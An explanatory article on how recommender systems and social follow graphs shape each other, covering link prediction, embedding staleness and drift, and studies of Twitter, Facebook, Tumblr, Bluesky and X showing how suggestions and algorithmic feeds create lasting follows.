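# Feedback loops between recommender systems and follow graphs, and why models trained on a fixed graph go stale

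## Follow graphs, recommenders and the loop that joins them

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a person will see from far more than anyone could look through. Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X use recommenders for two jobs. A people recommender suggests accounts to follow. Twitter's Who to Follow box, introduced in 2010, is one example. A content recommender selects posts for a feed, and many of those posts now come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Both learn from records of past behaviour, and one of the most useful is the list of who follows whom.

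Recommendations change that list. When users follow an account the platform suggests, the network is no longer the one the recommender learned from. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) explain why they built a simulated platform: "The recommender trained on yesterday's graph becomes stale." Whether this holds for real platforms in general depends on quantities that have to be measured, such as how many follows come from recommendations and how much accuracy a model loses as a result.

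### The follow graph

A graph is a network made up of nodes, with edges joining some of them. In a follow graph, each user is a node and each follow is an edge that points from the follower to the followed account. The edges have a direction because a follow doesn't have to be returned. A Facebook friendship needs the consent of both people, whereas anyone on Twitter could follow a stranger who never followed back. In *WTF*, the Twitter engineers' account of Who to Follow, Gupta, Goel and colleagues (2013) argued that most people there followed others out of shared interest and not because they knew each other, so they preferred the name "interest graph" to "social graph". By August 2012 the graph had more than 20 billion edges among active users alone. These were spread very unevenly, with over 1,000 accounts having more than a million followers and more than 25 having above ten million.

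Twitter kept the live graph in a database that handled tens of thousands of changes per second. Computing recommendations requires reading large parts of the graph at once, which that database did poorly, so the engineers computed them on a separate system with its own copy of the data. A frozen copy like this is called a graph snapshot, and it starts to differ from the live graph as soon as someone follows or unfollows an account.

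A user can follow an account through the platform only after exposure, which means being shown an account or a post. Suppose Ana follows Ben because the platform suggested him. That follow is an algorithmic edge. Ben then reposts Carla, whom Ana had never seen, and Ana follows her too. The platform didn't recommend Carla, but Ana found her only because of the earlier suggestion, so the second follow is a mediated edge. A friend-of-friend recommender, which suggests accounts followed by the accounts a user follows, could also have led Ana to Carla directly.

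### How feeds filled with posts from strangers

A decade ago, the feeds on Facebook and Instagram consisted mainly of posts from friends. Meta, which owns both, now calls content from a user's friends, followed Pages and joined groups "connected", and content from everyone else "unconnected". Facebook reported in 2021 that 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends (*Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*). Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2024) and its 2026 editions break down more recent views in Facebook's main feed in the United States, excluding ads.

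| Quarter | Friends | Groups joined | Followed public accounts | Unconnected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 30.6% | 14.7% | 11.2% | 31.9% | 11.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 19.2% | 14.3% | 14.7% | 39.0% | 12.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 20.2% | 14.6% | 14.8% | 36.6% | 13.8% |

Friends' posts lost about a third of their share of views in under two years. Posts from followed public accounts gained share, and connected posts together still made up half of all views in the latest quarter, so the graph still supplies much of what people see in Facebook's feed. These comparisons are rough. Meta warns in the companion guide to the *Widely Viewed Content Report* that its definitions may change, and it counts a view once a post has covered half the screen for a quarter of a second. A photo that someone scrolls past therefore counts as much as a video they watch to the end.

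The split is more lopsided when measured by time spent. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' content. Most of their Instagram time goes to Reels, short videos that all come from accounts they aren't connected to. TikTok built its app around a recommended feed from the start, and users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on that feed. X (2026) documents in its published code that its "For You" feed mixes posts from followed accounts with posts that a machine-learning system retrieves from other accounts.

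The court traced the change to six developments. Smartphones moved conversation among friends into group chats, mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, AI got better at choosing videos, TikTok arrived in 2018, and people grew less willing to post in public. The sixth was that friend lists had aged. Long-time users had collected college acquaintances and people they once met at a party, and an April 2022 email among Meta executives described many users' friend graphs as "stale". Copying the graph more often would not fix this, because even an accurate copy would contain the same old friendships.

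All this adds a source of new edges to the follow graph. A people recommender directly suggests accounts to follow, while an unconnected post only shows the user an unfamiliar account, which they may then follow.

### How a model predicts a follow

Link prediction connects a recommender to the follow graph by estimating which missing edges are likely to appear. To test a model, engineers take a snapshot of the graph, hide some of its follows and train on the rest. The model then scores the hidden follows along with random pairs of accounts that have no follow between them, and a good model ranks the hidden follows near the top. Hiding the most recent follows is a fairer test than hiding random ones, because a random choice leaves the training data full of follows that formed after those the model has to predict.

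The usual metric for this test is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random false one. Suppose the model gives one hidden follow a score of 0.7 and three non-follows scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The hidden follow scores higher than two of the three non-follows, so the AUC is 2/3, or about 0.67. A model that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

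A user who doesn't follow an account may have seen it and passed it over, or may never have seen it, so a missing follow doesn't mean that the user was uninterested. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this problem exposure bias in their survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. A model that treats every missing edge as a rejection will partly learn which accounts earlier recommenders showed.

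Most modern recommenders compute scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learns for each user, account or post so that likely matches get similar lists. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard method, the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the first number tracks an interest in cooking and the second an interest in football, although learned dimensions rarely have such clear meanings. If a user called Maya has the embedding (0.8, 0.2), a baker with (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for her and a goalkeeper with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, so the platform would suggest the baker.

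A graph neural network, or GNN, computes embeddings from the graph itself, by combining the features of a node's neighbours. In its plainest form:

new h_u = σ( W × average of h_v over all neighbours v of u )

Here h_u is the embedding of user u, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relations. Running the step twice brings in neighbours of neighbours. The graph attention network in Koley and Digrajkar's simulated platform replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns how much each neighbour should count.

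A single follow can change the model's predictions without any retraining. With W and σ left out of the formula, Maya's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the accounts she follows. She follows three accounts with embeddings (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.0) and (1.0, 0.4), so hers is (0.8, 0.2). She then accepts a suggestion to follow a football account at (0.0, 1.0). Her embedding moves to (0.6, 0.4), the goalkeeper's score rises from 0.26 to 0.42, and more football suggestions become likely.

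### The loop in five steps

Let t count the rounds, and let G_t be the follow graph at the start of round t.

1. **Collect.** The platform freezes G_t and joins it to its logs of what users saw and did. The result is the training data, D_t.
2. **Train.** Engineers fit the model to D_t, which gives the weights θ_t.
3. **Show.** The recommender uses θ_t to score accounts or posts for each user and displays the highest. These exposures are X_t.
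4. **Follow.** Users follow some accounts. The new follows, F_t, include algorithmic edges, mediated edges and follows that owe nothing to the recommender.
5. **Update.** The new follows join the graph, and any unfollows, U_t, leave it: G_{t+1} = G_t + F_t − U_t. The next round collects D_{t+1} from this altered graph.

Chen and colleagues describe the same loop for recommenders in general, in three stages that run from user to data, data to model, and model back to user. The follow graph makes the loop tighter than it is in, say, a film service. Watching a film and following an account both add a line to the log, but a follow also changes which posts count as connected for that user from then on, and which neighbours a GNN averages for the user and for people a step or two away. De Pasquale and colleagues analyse such loops with control theory, the mathematics engineers use for autopilots,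 and describe them as positive feedback, in which small distortions in what the system shows can compound.

Real platforms don't have to run these steps at the same rate. The retraining interval, the time between two updates of the weights, may be much longer than the time between two snapshots of the graph. If the platform last trained the model k rounds ago, it is applying θ_{t−k} to users whose follow graph is now G_t. The training window, the span of past data used for training, also matters because a long window mixes many earlier versions of the graph.

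### What can be out of date

Model staleness is the loss of prediction quality caused by time passing since the last update to a model's data, embeddings or weights. Stale models can therefore have quite different faults, and the example of Maya's football follow shows how they differ.

If the snapshot used to look up neighbours is old, the GNN still averages her three earlier accounts and gets (0.8, 0.2), however good its weights are. A fresh copy of the graph fixes this.

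The stored embeddings may be old even when the snapshot is new. Platforms commonly compute embeddings in advance, because searching a table is much faster than running a network over millions of candidates for every request. If the table was computed last night, Maya stays at (0.8, 0.2) until the next computation. This delay is a bigger problem for posts than for people. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, finance chief Susan Li said that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's Feed was less than a day old. A table of post embeddings rebuilt only once a day would miss much of that content.

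Finally, the weights may be old. The system has then recorded Maya's new follow and recomputed her embedding, but W still reflects how neighbours related to future follows when the model was last trained. Only retraining fixes this, and it is usually the most expensive repair. Separate training runs can also assign different meanings to the same position in the embedding, so the dot product of an old model's embedding and a new model's may be meaningless. Engineers who replace the weights therefore generally have to rebuild the table too.

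Stale posts, such as news items overtaken by later ones, are a different problem from stale models. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses stale posts by filtering them out.

### Drift, and who causes it

Old weights do no harm if the world they describe stays put. To say what has moved, it helps to borrow a piece of notation from Chen and colleagues. Let U be a user, I an item (here, an account) and R the response, follow or no follow. The distribution of the data splits into two factors:

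p(U, I, R) = p(U, I) × p(R | U, I)

The first factor is the mix of inputs, or which users come across which accounts. The second is the chance that a user follows an account after coming across it. Chen and colleagues use the split to compare biased data with ideal data, but it works just as well for comparing March with June. If a wave of football fans joins in June, the first factor changes. These users were rare in the training data, but the model may still predict well if it had enough examples of them. If cooking fans lose interest in recipe accounts, the second factor changes, and what the model learned about them is now wrong. This second kind of change is called concept drift. Koley and Digrajkar use the term more loosely, for the whole problem of a graph moving away from the one the model was trained on.

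Whether a change is concept drift or a shift in the mix of users depends on the model's inputs. Someone who already follows forty bakers may have little interest in following another. If the inputs include the number of bakers each user follows, an increase in these users can be treated as a shift in the mix, because such users existed before and are now more common. Without that count, users with the same inputs as before start to behave differently, which is concept drift.

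Elections, holidays and new users change follow data whatever the recommender does. Recommendation-induced drift is the part of the change that the recommender causes, through the exposures X_t and the follows that result from them. Its size is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without recommendations, but a live platform observes only what happened. Koley and Digrajkar can run their simulated platform twice from the same starting point, with and without recommendations. The nearest equivalent on a real service is to withhold recommendations from a random group of users, but recommendations to everyone else still change the network around them.

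## How follow suggestions change who follows whom

A user who accepts a follow suggestion adds an edge to the graph with one tap, and on some networks these edges make up a large part of the graph. According to LinkedIn's *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012), the People You May Know feature produced more than half of all connections on the site. That figure includes connections between people who would have found each other without the feature, and it doesn't show which members gained the most connections. Twitter offers better evidence on both points because it added Who to Follow when its network was already large, so researchers could compare the graph before and after.

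### Two steps through the graph

Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, describe a friend-of-friend recommender as a two-step random walk. The walk starts at a user, moves to one of the accounts they follow, then moves to one of the accounts that account follows, with every option equally likely at each step. The recommender suggests the account where the walk ends.

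Suppose Ana follows Ben and Dev, Ben follows Carla and Elif, and Dev follows only Carla. Half of all walks from Ana go through Ben and then split evenly between Carla and Elif. The other half go through Dev and end at Carla. A walk therefore ends at Carla with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 and at Elif with probability 1/4. Walks are more likely to end at an account if many of the people Ana follows also follow it, especially if they follow few others.

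Twitter's real system was more elaborate. Gupta and colleagues explain that it first ran longer random walks from each user to find about 500 accounts close to that user, which the engineers called the user's "circle of trust". It then took the accounts that this circle follows and scored both groups by walking back and forth between them, so that an account scored well if users similar to Ana followed it. The standard version blended the results of about 20 algorithms. It refreshed its copy of the graph only once a day and so had almost no data on people who had just joined, so the engineers built separate real-time algorithms for them.

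The engineers also tested offline how well new algorithms could predict recent follows from an older snapshot of the graph. Some of those follows were responses to Who to Follow itself, so the test favored algorithms that resembled the ones already running.

### The launch of Who to Follow

On 30 July 2010 Twitter began to show each user three suggested accounts beside their timeline, and the feature reached everyone within about a week. Su and colleagues treated the launch as a natural experiment. They counted all new edges on Twitter in the four weeks before the launch and the four weeks after the rollout. Counting only clicks on the "Follow" button would have included people who would have followed the account anyway and missed people who saw a suggestion, didn't click, and followed the account later. The daily average of new edges rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million, or 22%. The increase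 remained statistically significant after they controlled for growth in the number of users and for the day of the week, and Twitter released no other major product at that time.

Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. The rate rose by roughly 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with 100,000 or more.

The make-up of new follows also changed, but only by a few percentage points. One measure is whether a follow closes a triangle, meaning the two accounts already had a neighbour in common. If Ana follows Ben and Ben follows Carla, Ana closes a triangle when she follows Carla.

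| Share of new follows | Before | After | Implied share among the extra follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% | 54% |
| The followed account follows back | 38% | 36% | 27% |
| Close at least one triangle | 72% | 75% | 88% |

The last column is calculated from the figures in Su and colleagues. Before the launch, 38% of 7.7 million daily follows, or 2.9 million, led to a follow back. Afterwards it was 36% of 9.5 million, or 3.4 million. If the follows that people were already making kept their old mix, only about half a million of the extra 1.8 million led to a follow back, or 27%. Rounding in the published percentages could move each of these estimates by about five points either way, which is too little to erase the contrast. The extra follows went to popular accounts far more often than ordinary follows did, and those accounts seldom followed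 back.

A friend-of-friend recommender can only suggest accounts two steps away, so following a suggested account closes a triangle. It also ranks accounts higher when the user could reach them by many paths, which is why the median number of triangles that a new follow closed rose from five to seven.

### Why popular accounts gained the most

An obvious explanation is that the recommender showed popular accounts too often. Su and colleagues tested this mathematically, using a model of the graph that keeps each account's number of followers and follows but connects them at random. Their Theorem 1 gives the chance that the two-step walk from user i ends at another account j:

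Pr(i is shown j) = (d_j / |E|) × (1 − ε_i)

Here d_j is the number of followers j has and |E| is the number of edges in the graph. The term ε_i corrects for rare walks that loop back to i, and with billions of edges it is too small to matter.

To see why this holds, we can think of each follow as ending in a slot on the followed account, so that j has d_j of the |E| slots. The first step of the walk takes Ana to some account, say Ben, and the second step picks one of Ben's follows at random. Because the model connects edges at random, that follow is equally likely to end in almost any slot in the graph, so it ends at j with probability of about d_j / |E|. The probability is the same if the first step leads to Dev, so the first step doesn't affect it. An account with a million followers therefore gets a thousand times as many suggestions as one with a thousand followers, which is the same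 number per follower.

Real networks have communities and their links aren't random, so Su and colleagues checked the result against Twitter's logs. They used a week from October 2015 because the 2010 logs no longer existed. Suggestions per follower varied by at most a factor of two between the smallest accounts and those with over ten million followers. The largest accounts got somewhat fewer per follower, probably because Twitter had deliberately reduced their weight to make the suggestions more diverse.

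If each account gets the same number of suggestions per follower, and users accept them at the same rate, then suggestions add the same percentage to every account's followers each day. This is a larger boost, relative to previous growth, for popular accounts because they had been growing more slowly. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers were growing by about 0.1% a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. One reason for the difference is that a very popular account's followers share many of their own followers. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million distinct followers of followers, or 1,000 for each follower. An account with a million followers had about ten million, or ten for each follower.

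Su and colleagues illustrate the effect with suggestions that add 0.05% a day to every account:

| Followers | New followers a day without suggestions | Added by suggestions | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3 (0.3%) | 0.5 | 17% |

Their Lemma 1 states this in general form. Let g(x) be the number of new followers that an account with x followers gains per day without suggestions, and let cx be the number that suggestions add. Growth with suggestions, divided by growth without them, is

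z(x) = (g(x) + cx) / g(x) = 1 + c × x / g(x)

If g is positive and concave, meaning each additional follower adds less to growth than the one before, then g(x) rises more slowly than x, so x / g(x) and the boost both increase with x. In the example, c is 0.0005 and x / g(x) for the larger account is 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000, which gives z = 1.5.

Users also accepted suggestions of popular accounts much more often. In the 2015 data, the follow-through rate (the share of suggestions that lead to an immediate follow) was more than three times the average for the most popular accounts. People may prefer names they recognise, or the recommender may make better suggestions of popular accounts because it has more data on them.

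It is hard to say how much each factor contributed. The 0.05% is illustrative, so its close match to the measured gains of 50% and 15% doesn't prove that the difference in natural growth explains the whole gap. The acceptance rates come from five years after the launch, when more people used Twitter on phones and the algorithm had changed. Su and colleagues also describe an experiment at IBM by Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010), who divided users of the company's internal social network into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one of four recommenders. The friend-of-friend recommender also gave popular users a disproportionate share of the gains there.

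### How many of these follows would have happened anyway

A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish follows that happened only because of a suggestion from follows that a suggestion brought forward. If Who to Follow suggested Carla to Ana in August, and Ana would otherwise have followed her in October, the August count goes up but the graph at the end of the year is the same. Su and colleagues accept that this probably explains some of the extra edges. They also point out that it is hard to know what would have happened without Who to Follow, since people might have relied on published lists of accounts to follow, which could have favoured celebrities even more.

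Evidence from Facebook suggests that friend recommendations affect which friendships form as well as how many. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, studied the launch of People You May Know on 26 March 2008, using dated friendships from Facebook's New Orleans network. They fitted one trend to the days before the launch and another to the days after, and took the gap between the two at the launch date as the effect, which assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued. Before the launch, users in the data formed about 314 new friendships a day. The estimated jump was between 201 and 319 more a day with one statistical method, depending on how heavily they smoothed the data, and 356 with another, an increase of 64% to 113%. The average number of triangles that each new friendship closed rose by about 64%, from 6.0 to 9.9.

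Malik and Pfeffer also report an earlier analysis of the same launch by Zignani and colleagues (2014), who measured how long the newly connected pairs had already had the chance to become friends. About 60% of the additional friendships joined people who had had that chance for more than six months, and 20% joined people who had had it for more than a year. Many of these people might never have connected on their own. The finding also means that a new feature starts with a backlog of such pairs. Once users have worked through it, the effect is likely to be smaller than in the first weeks.

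Both launch studies rely on short periods around a single date, and the New Orleans data cover only about half of that network's users. *Do you know*, an IBM paper, covers four months and also reports a very large effect on the number of connections, from a widget in the company's employee directory that suggested one colleague at a time and gave reasons for each. Even a few months may be too short to show how a network will change over time. In simulations from *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions reduced inequality in the number of connections at first but increased it substantially in the long run.

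### Popular accounts, more varied choices

On Tumblr, a blogging platform where users follow each other's blogs, suggestions led users to follow more varied accounts, although sending everyone towards popular accounts might be expected to make their choices more alike. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, analysed the networks of 170 million users of Tumblr and the photo-sharing site Flickr. For Tumblr, they also compared the log of suggestions shown with the log of new follows, and counted a follow as recommended if it came shortly after the suggestion appeared. They had no such records for Flickr.

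Tumblr's suggestions favoured popular accounts, as Twitter's did. In a sample of 200,000 follows, half of them recommended, the typical recommended blog had about ten times as many followers as the typical blog that users found themselves. For recommended follows, the overlap between the user's neighbours and the blog's was also about four times as large. Recommended blogs were much less likely than the others to be unconnected to everything else the user followed. Still, 27% of recommended follows closed no triangle, because Tumblr also suggested blogs on topics that users had chosen when they signed up.

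To study diversity, Aiello and Barbieri grouped users who had joined within 30 days of each other and whose first few follows were identical and in the same order. Within each group, they compared users whose next follow was recommended with users who chose theirs unprompted. They measured diversity by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone follows the same account next and 1 if everyone follows a different one. If two of four users choose one blog and the other two choose another, it is 0.5. Across about 25,000 matched groups, the users who took a recommendation made more diverse choices, whether they had one follow in common or five.

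These results are compatible because popularity and variety are different measures. Without suggestions, four new users who follow the same football blog might all go on to follow the same famous player, since new users tend to start with popular accounts. Tumblr showed only four suggestions at a time and reshuffled them from a larger pool whenever the page reloaded, so with suggestions they might instead follow four different popular blogs. Their choices would be more varied even if all four blogs were more popular than the average Tumblr blog.

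The comparison is weaker than a true experiment because users chose whether to take a suggestion, and those who did may already have been more adventurous. It also covered only the next follow or two, early in a user's time on Tumblr, so it doesn't show that suggestions made the network as a whole more diverse.

In Aiello and Barbieri's data, a simple classifier could also distinguish recommended follows from spontaneous ones, with an AUC of 0.795. It used six features, including the blog's popularity, its overlap with the user's neighbours and the age of the user's account. Adding account age to a basic model for ordinary link prediction raised the AUC from 0.893 to 0.938, because people follow popular accounts early on and friends of friends later. A model without account age would treat both stages the same way.

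### Users who take every suggestion

Most people ignore most suggestions, which makes it hard to see what kind of network the recommender would build by itself. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) removed human choice by using 20 automated Twitter accounts, created in September 2022. Each began by following one candidate for the US Senate. Half then followed everyone that Who to Follow suggested on the home page, four to six accounts twice a day. The other half ignored the suggestions and followed people retweeted by accounts they already followed. The networks took three to eight weeks to grow.

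The accounts that took suggestions ended up following far more popular users than those that relied on retweets. For accounts that started with a Democrat, the median follower count of the users they followed was about 396,000 with suggestions and 22,000 with retweets. For those that started with a Republican, it was 232,000 and 29,000. But Duskin and colleagues found medians of 421,000 (Democrat) and 252,000 (Republican) in a sample of real people who followed the same candidates, so by that comparison the suggestions didn't favour popular accounts. Neither baseline is free of the recommender's influence, since real users had been seeing suggestions for years.

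The suggested accounts were also more likely to follow one another. Between 18% and 19% of the possible follows among them existed, compared with 7% to 13% in the networks built from retweets, and more of those follows were mutual. This is compatible with the fall in follow-backs at the 2010 launch, because celebrities can follow one another without following their fans. Su and colleagues studied whether popular accounts follow their new followers back, while Duskin and colleagues left out the automated accounts' own follows and studied ties among the accounts that the automated accounts followed.

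These networks were tight but politically mixed, so they weren't clear echo chambers. When automated users started by following a Republican, 20% of the accounts they followed leaned right if they took suggestions, and 79% did if they relied on retweets. For real followers of the same candidates, the figure was 43%. The experiment was small, one of the accounts was suspended, and an account that begins with a single follow and accepts everything isn't a typical user.

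Twitter ran a much larger experiment with real people. Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, started with 4.2 million people who joined in 2016 and found about 500,000 for whom Twitter had enough suggestions to offer a real choice of networks. They randomly assigned these users to see either Twitter's usual suggestions or 20 suggestions from one, two or three clusters of similar accounts. Two accounts counted as similar if the same people followed them. For example, two accounts that each have 100 followers and share eight of them have a similarity of 8 / √(100 × 100) = 0.08.

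About 2% of the users followed all 20 suggested accounts, many using a "follow all" button. In this group the average similarity was 0.084 for people who saw a single cluster and 0.051 for people who saw three, and the gap persisted as they followed others. Changing the suggestions at sign-up therefore changed the graph around these users for some time. Among people who ended up following 30 accounts, however, the differences between the conditions were small, because they had mixed the suggestions with their own choices. The researchers found no significant effect on whether people were still using Twitter three months later.

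Because the experiment used random assignment, it is the strongest causal evidence that suggestions can influence whom a user follows. But few people accepted every suggestion, and those who did were unusual. Everyone received suggestions, and only the suggested accounts varied, so the experiment can't show how many follows suggestions create in total.

### Lists made by people

Suggestions made by people can also have these effects. In June 2024 Bluesky, a Twitter-like network, introduced starter packs, which are lists of up to 150 accounts that any user can create and others can follow with one tap. *Who Belongs Together* (2026) classes them as a non-algorithmic form of recommendation. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) traced their use across all of Bluesky, where follows are public. Bluesky doesn't record when someone uses a pack, so the researchers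 looked for bursts of follows that matched a pack's members. This method misses anyone who picked accounts from a pack one by one.

By the end of 2024, starter packs had created about 309 million edges, or 20% of the follow graph, although only 4.4% of users had ever followed a whole pack. In December, they accounted for over 40% of new follows each day. About 94% of the edges still existed at the end of the year, but many were only weeks old, so it was too early to know how long they would last.

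Popular accounts gained here too. Accounts that appeared in many packs already had more followers before the feature existed, and the gap widened afterwards. Accounts in packs had gained 39% more new followers than similar accounts in no pack after one week, and 85% more after four weeks. The researchers matched accounts on followers, age and activity, but people who compile packs may notice qualities that those measures don't capture. Even so, the pattern supports Su and colleagues' suspicion that without Twitter's recommender, people would have turned to lists that favoured well-known accounts.

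Balduf and colleagues also deleted every edge that came from a pack from the finished graph. The average number of accounts a user followed dropped from 62 to 50, but the largest group of users who could all reach one another through follows barely shrank, from 16.61 million to 16.58 million. The researchers concluded that packs mostly add ties within existing communities. The test is limited, though, because it leaves in place the mediated edges that grew out of the packs, such as a follow of someone whom a pack member reposted.

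## How recommended posts turn into lasting follows

A feed can add edges to the follow graph by recommending posts, even if it never suggests accounts to follow. Maya, the cooking fan from the earlier example, could have found her football account through a recommended clip by a player she had never heard of. Once she follows him, she will keep seeing his posts even if she switches to a feed with no recommendations.

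X now ranks posts partly by how likely they are to lead to a follow. *What changed*, a guide to the code that X published in 2026, lists "follow author" among the actions that the ranking model predicts for each post, along with likes, replies and reposts. The system weights these predictions and combines them into a score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a follow has a weight of 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a follow scores 0.10. A post with a 7% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a follow scores 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12, so it ranks higher.

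Very few exposures end in a follow. Kurek, Budak and colleagues tested this with advertisements on X in *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025). They used the ads to ask people who followed accounts known for spreading health misinformation to follow either the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of scientists who explain health research. X displayed the ads 28,582 times, and users clicked on about 1% of them. The researchers could count follows only for Those Nerdy Girls, which gained three from 14,471 views. These ads had an unreceptive audience, whereas a feed chooses posts to suit each user's interests. But even at a rate of one follow per 5,000 posts, a user who saw 100 posts by strangers every day would follow about one new account every seven weeks.

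### An experiment with two feeds

In 2023, X users could choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" used X's algorithm, which added posts by strangers and hid some posts by followed accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used the two tabs to run an experiment without X's cooperation.

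The polling company YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% were on the chronological one. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they already used, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people completed a second survey, and 85% of them reported sticking to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

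The study drew attention mainly for its political findings. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up more likely to share Republican policy priorities and to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching in the other direction had no detectable effect on these views, and neither switch changed which party people identified with.

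To find out why, the researchers obtained X handles from 2,387 participants and collected their follow lists after the second survey. They then used the language model Llama 3 to classify the followed accounts by political leaning and type.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Conservative accounts | Political activist accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 8.0% | 12.0% |
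| Chronological | Algorithmic | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Gauthier and colleagues describe these figures as the percentage of users who follow at least one account of that kind. By that description, switching the algorithm on raised the share of users following at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of 0.5 to 7.0 percentage points.

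The figures make more sense as the average share of conservative accounts among those each user follows. The two groups that started on the chronological feed had only 286 and 270 members, and a yes-or-no measure in groups of that size would have a margin of error of about five points, not three. The researchers' regression chart also labels the outcome "Conservative share". On this reading, a typical user who follows 100 accounts would follow about 12 conservative ones instead of 8. Under either reading, the algorithm moved the follow lists in the same direction.

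Conservative political activists accounted for all of the increase in activist follows. Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on follows of liberal accounts or news outlets. Exposure alone doesn't explain the difference, because the algorithm raised the share of posts by liberal activists from 12.9% to 16.1%, slightly more than the rise for conservative activists, from 8.4% to 11.0%. Liberal users may already have followed the activists they liked, or conservative and independent users may have been more receptive to what they saw.

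Gauthier and colleagues also checked whether the new follows changed what people would see without the algorithm. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds, regardless of which one they used. At the end of the experiment, conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment. Since the chronological feed draws on followed accounts, the extra posts must come largely from the change in follows.

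This is the clearest evidence that the algorithm's influence carries over into a feed that doesn't use it, but it comes from a small sample. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If their starting feeds were split as in the full sample, the comparison rests on about 145 of them. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

### Why switching off does not undo switching on

In each round of the loop, the new follows F_t join the graph and the unfollows U_t leave it. Over T rounds this adds up to:

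G_T = G_0 + (F_0 + F_1 + … + F_{T−1}) − (U_0 + U_1 + … + U_{T−1})

If the platform switches off its recommender at round T, it stops adding algorithmic edges, but the earlier ones remain until users unfollow those accounts. Kurek and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely unfollow accounts, even those that spread health misinformation. If users dropped 1% of their follows each month, about 89% would remain after a year. Switching off the recommender therefore doesn't undo its past effect on the graph.

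The X experiment fits this explanation. People who left the algorithmic feed saw more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the mix of accounts they followed didn't detectably change. Many of the news posts came from accounts they already followed, whose posts the algorithm had hidden. This null result is fairly precise because more than three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. Based on the published figures, leaving the algorithmic feed is unlikely to have reduced conservative follows by more than about 0.07 standard deviations, whereas switching to it raised them by 0.17.

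If Maya moves to the chronological feed, posts by strangers disappear, but a GNN still averages in the football account and gives her the embedding (0.6, 0.4) instead of her earlier (0.8, 0.2). A platform that switched off its recommender to collect cleaner data would have the same problem, because users would keep reacting to posts from accounts they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues measured the change in the graph and not the accuracy of any model, so their results can't be used to estimate how much worse a recommender's predictions would become.

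Removing follows may have more lasting effects. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers, in two experiments with 494 and 1,133 participants. Their feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effects lasted at least six months. The outcome is attitudes, but the result supports the idea that much of a feed's influence comes from the accounts a user follows.

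### The Meta experiment of 2020

In an earlier and larger experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and polarisation didn't change significantly over three months. This seemed to show that feed algorithms have little effect on politics.

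Gauthier and colleagues suggest this happened because people had already followed the accounts the algorithm promoted and kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, and on X that had no political effect either. They also point to a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes the posts of followed accounts as well as the algorithm.

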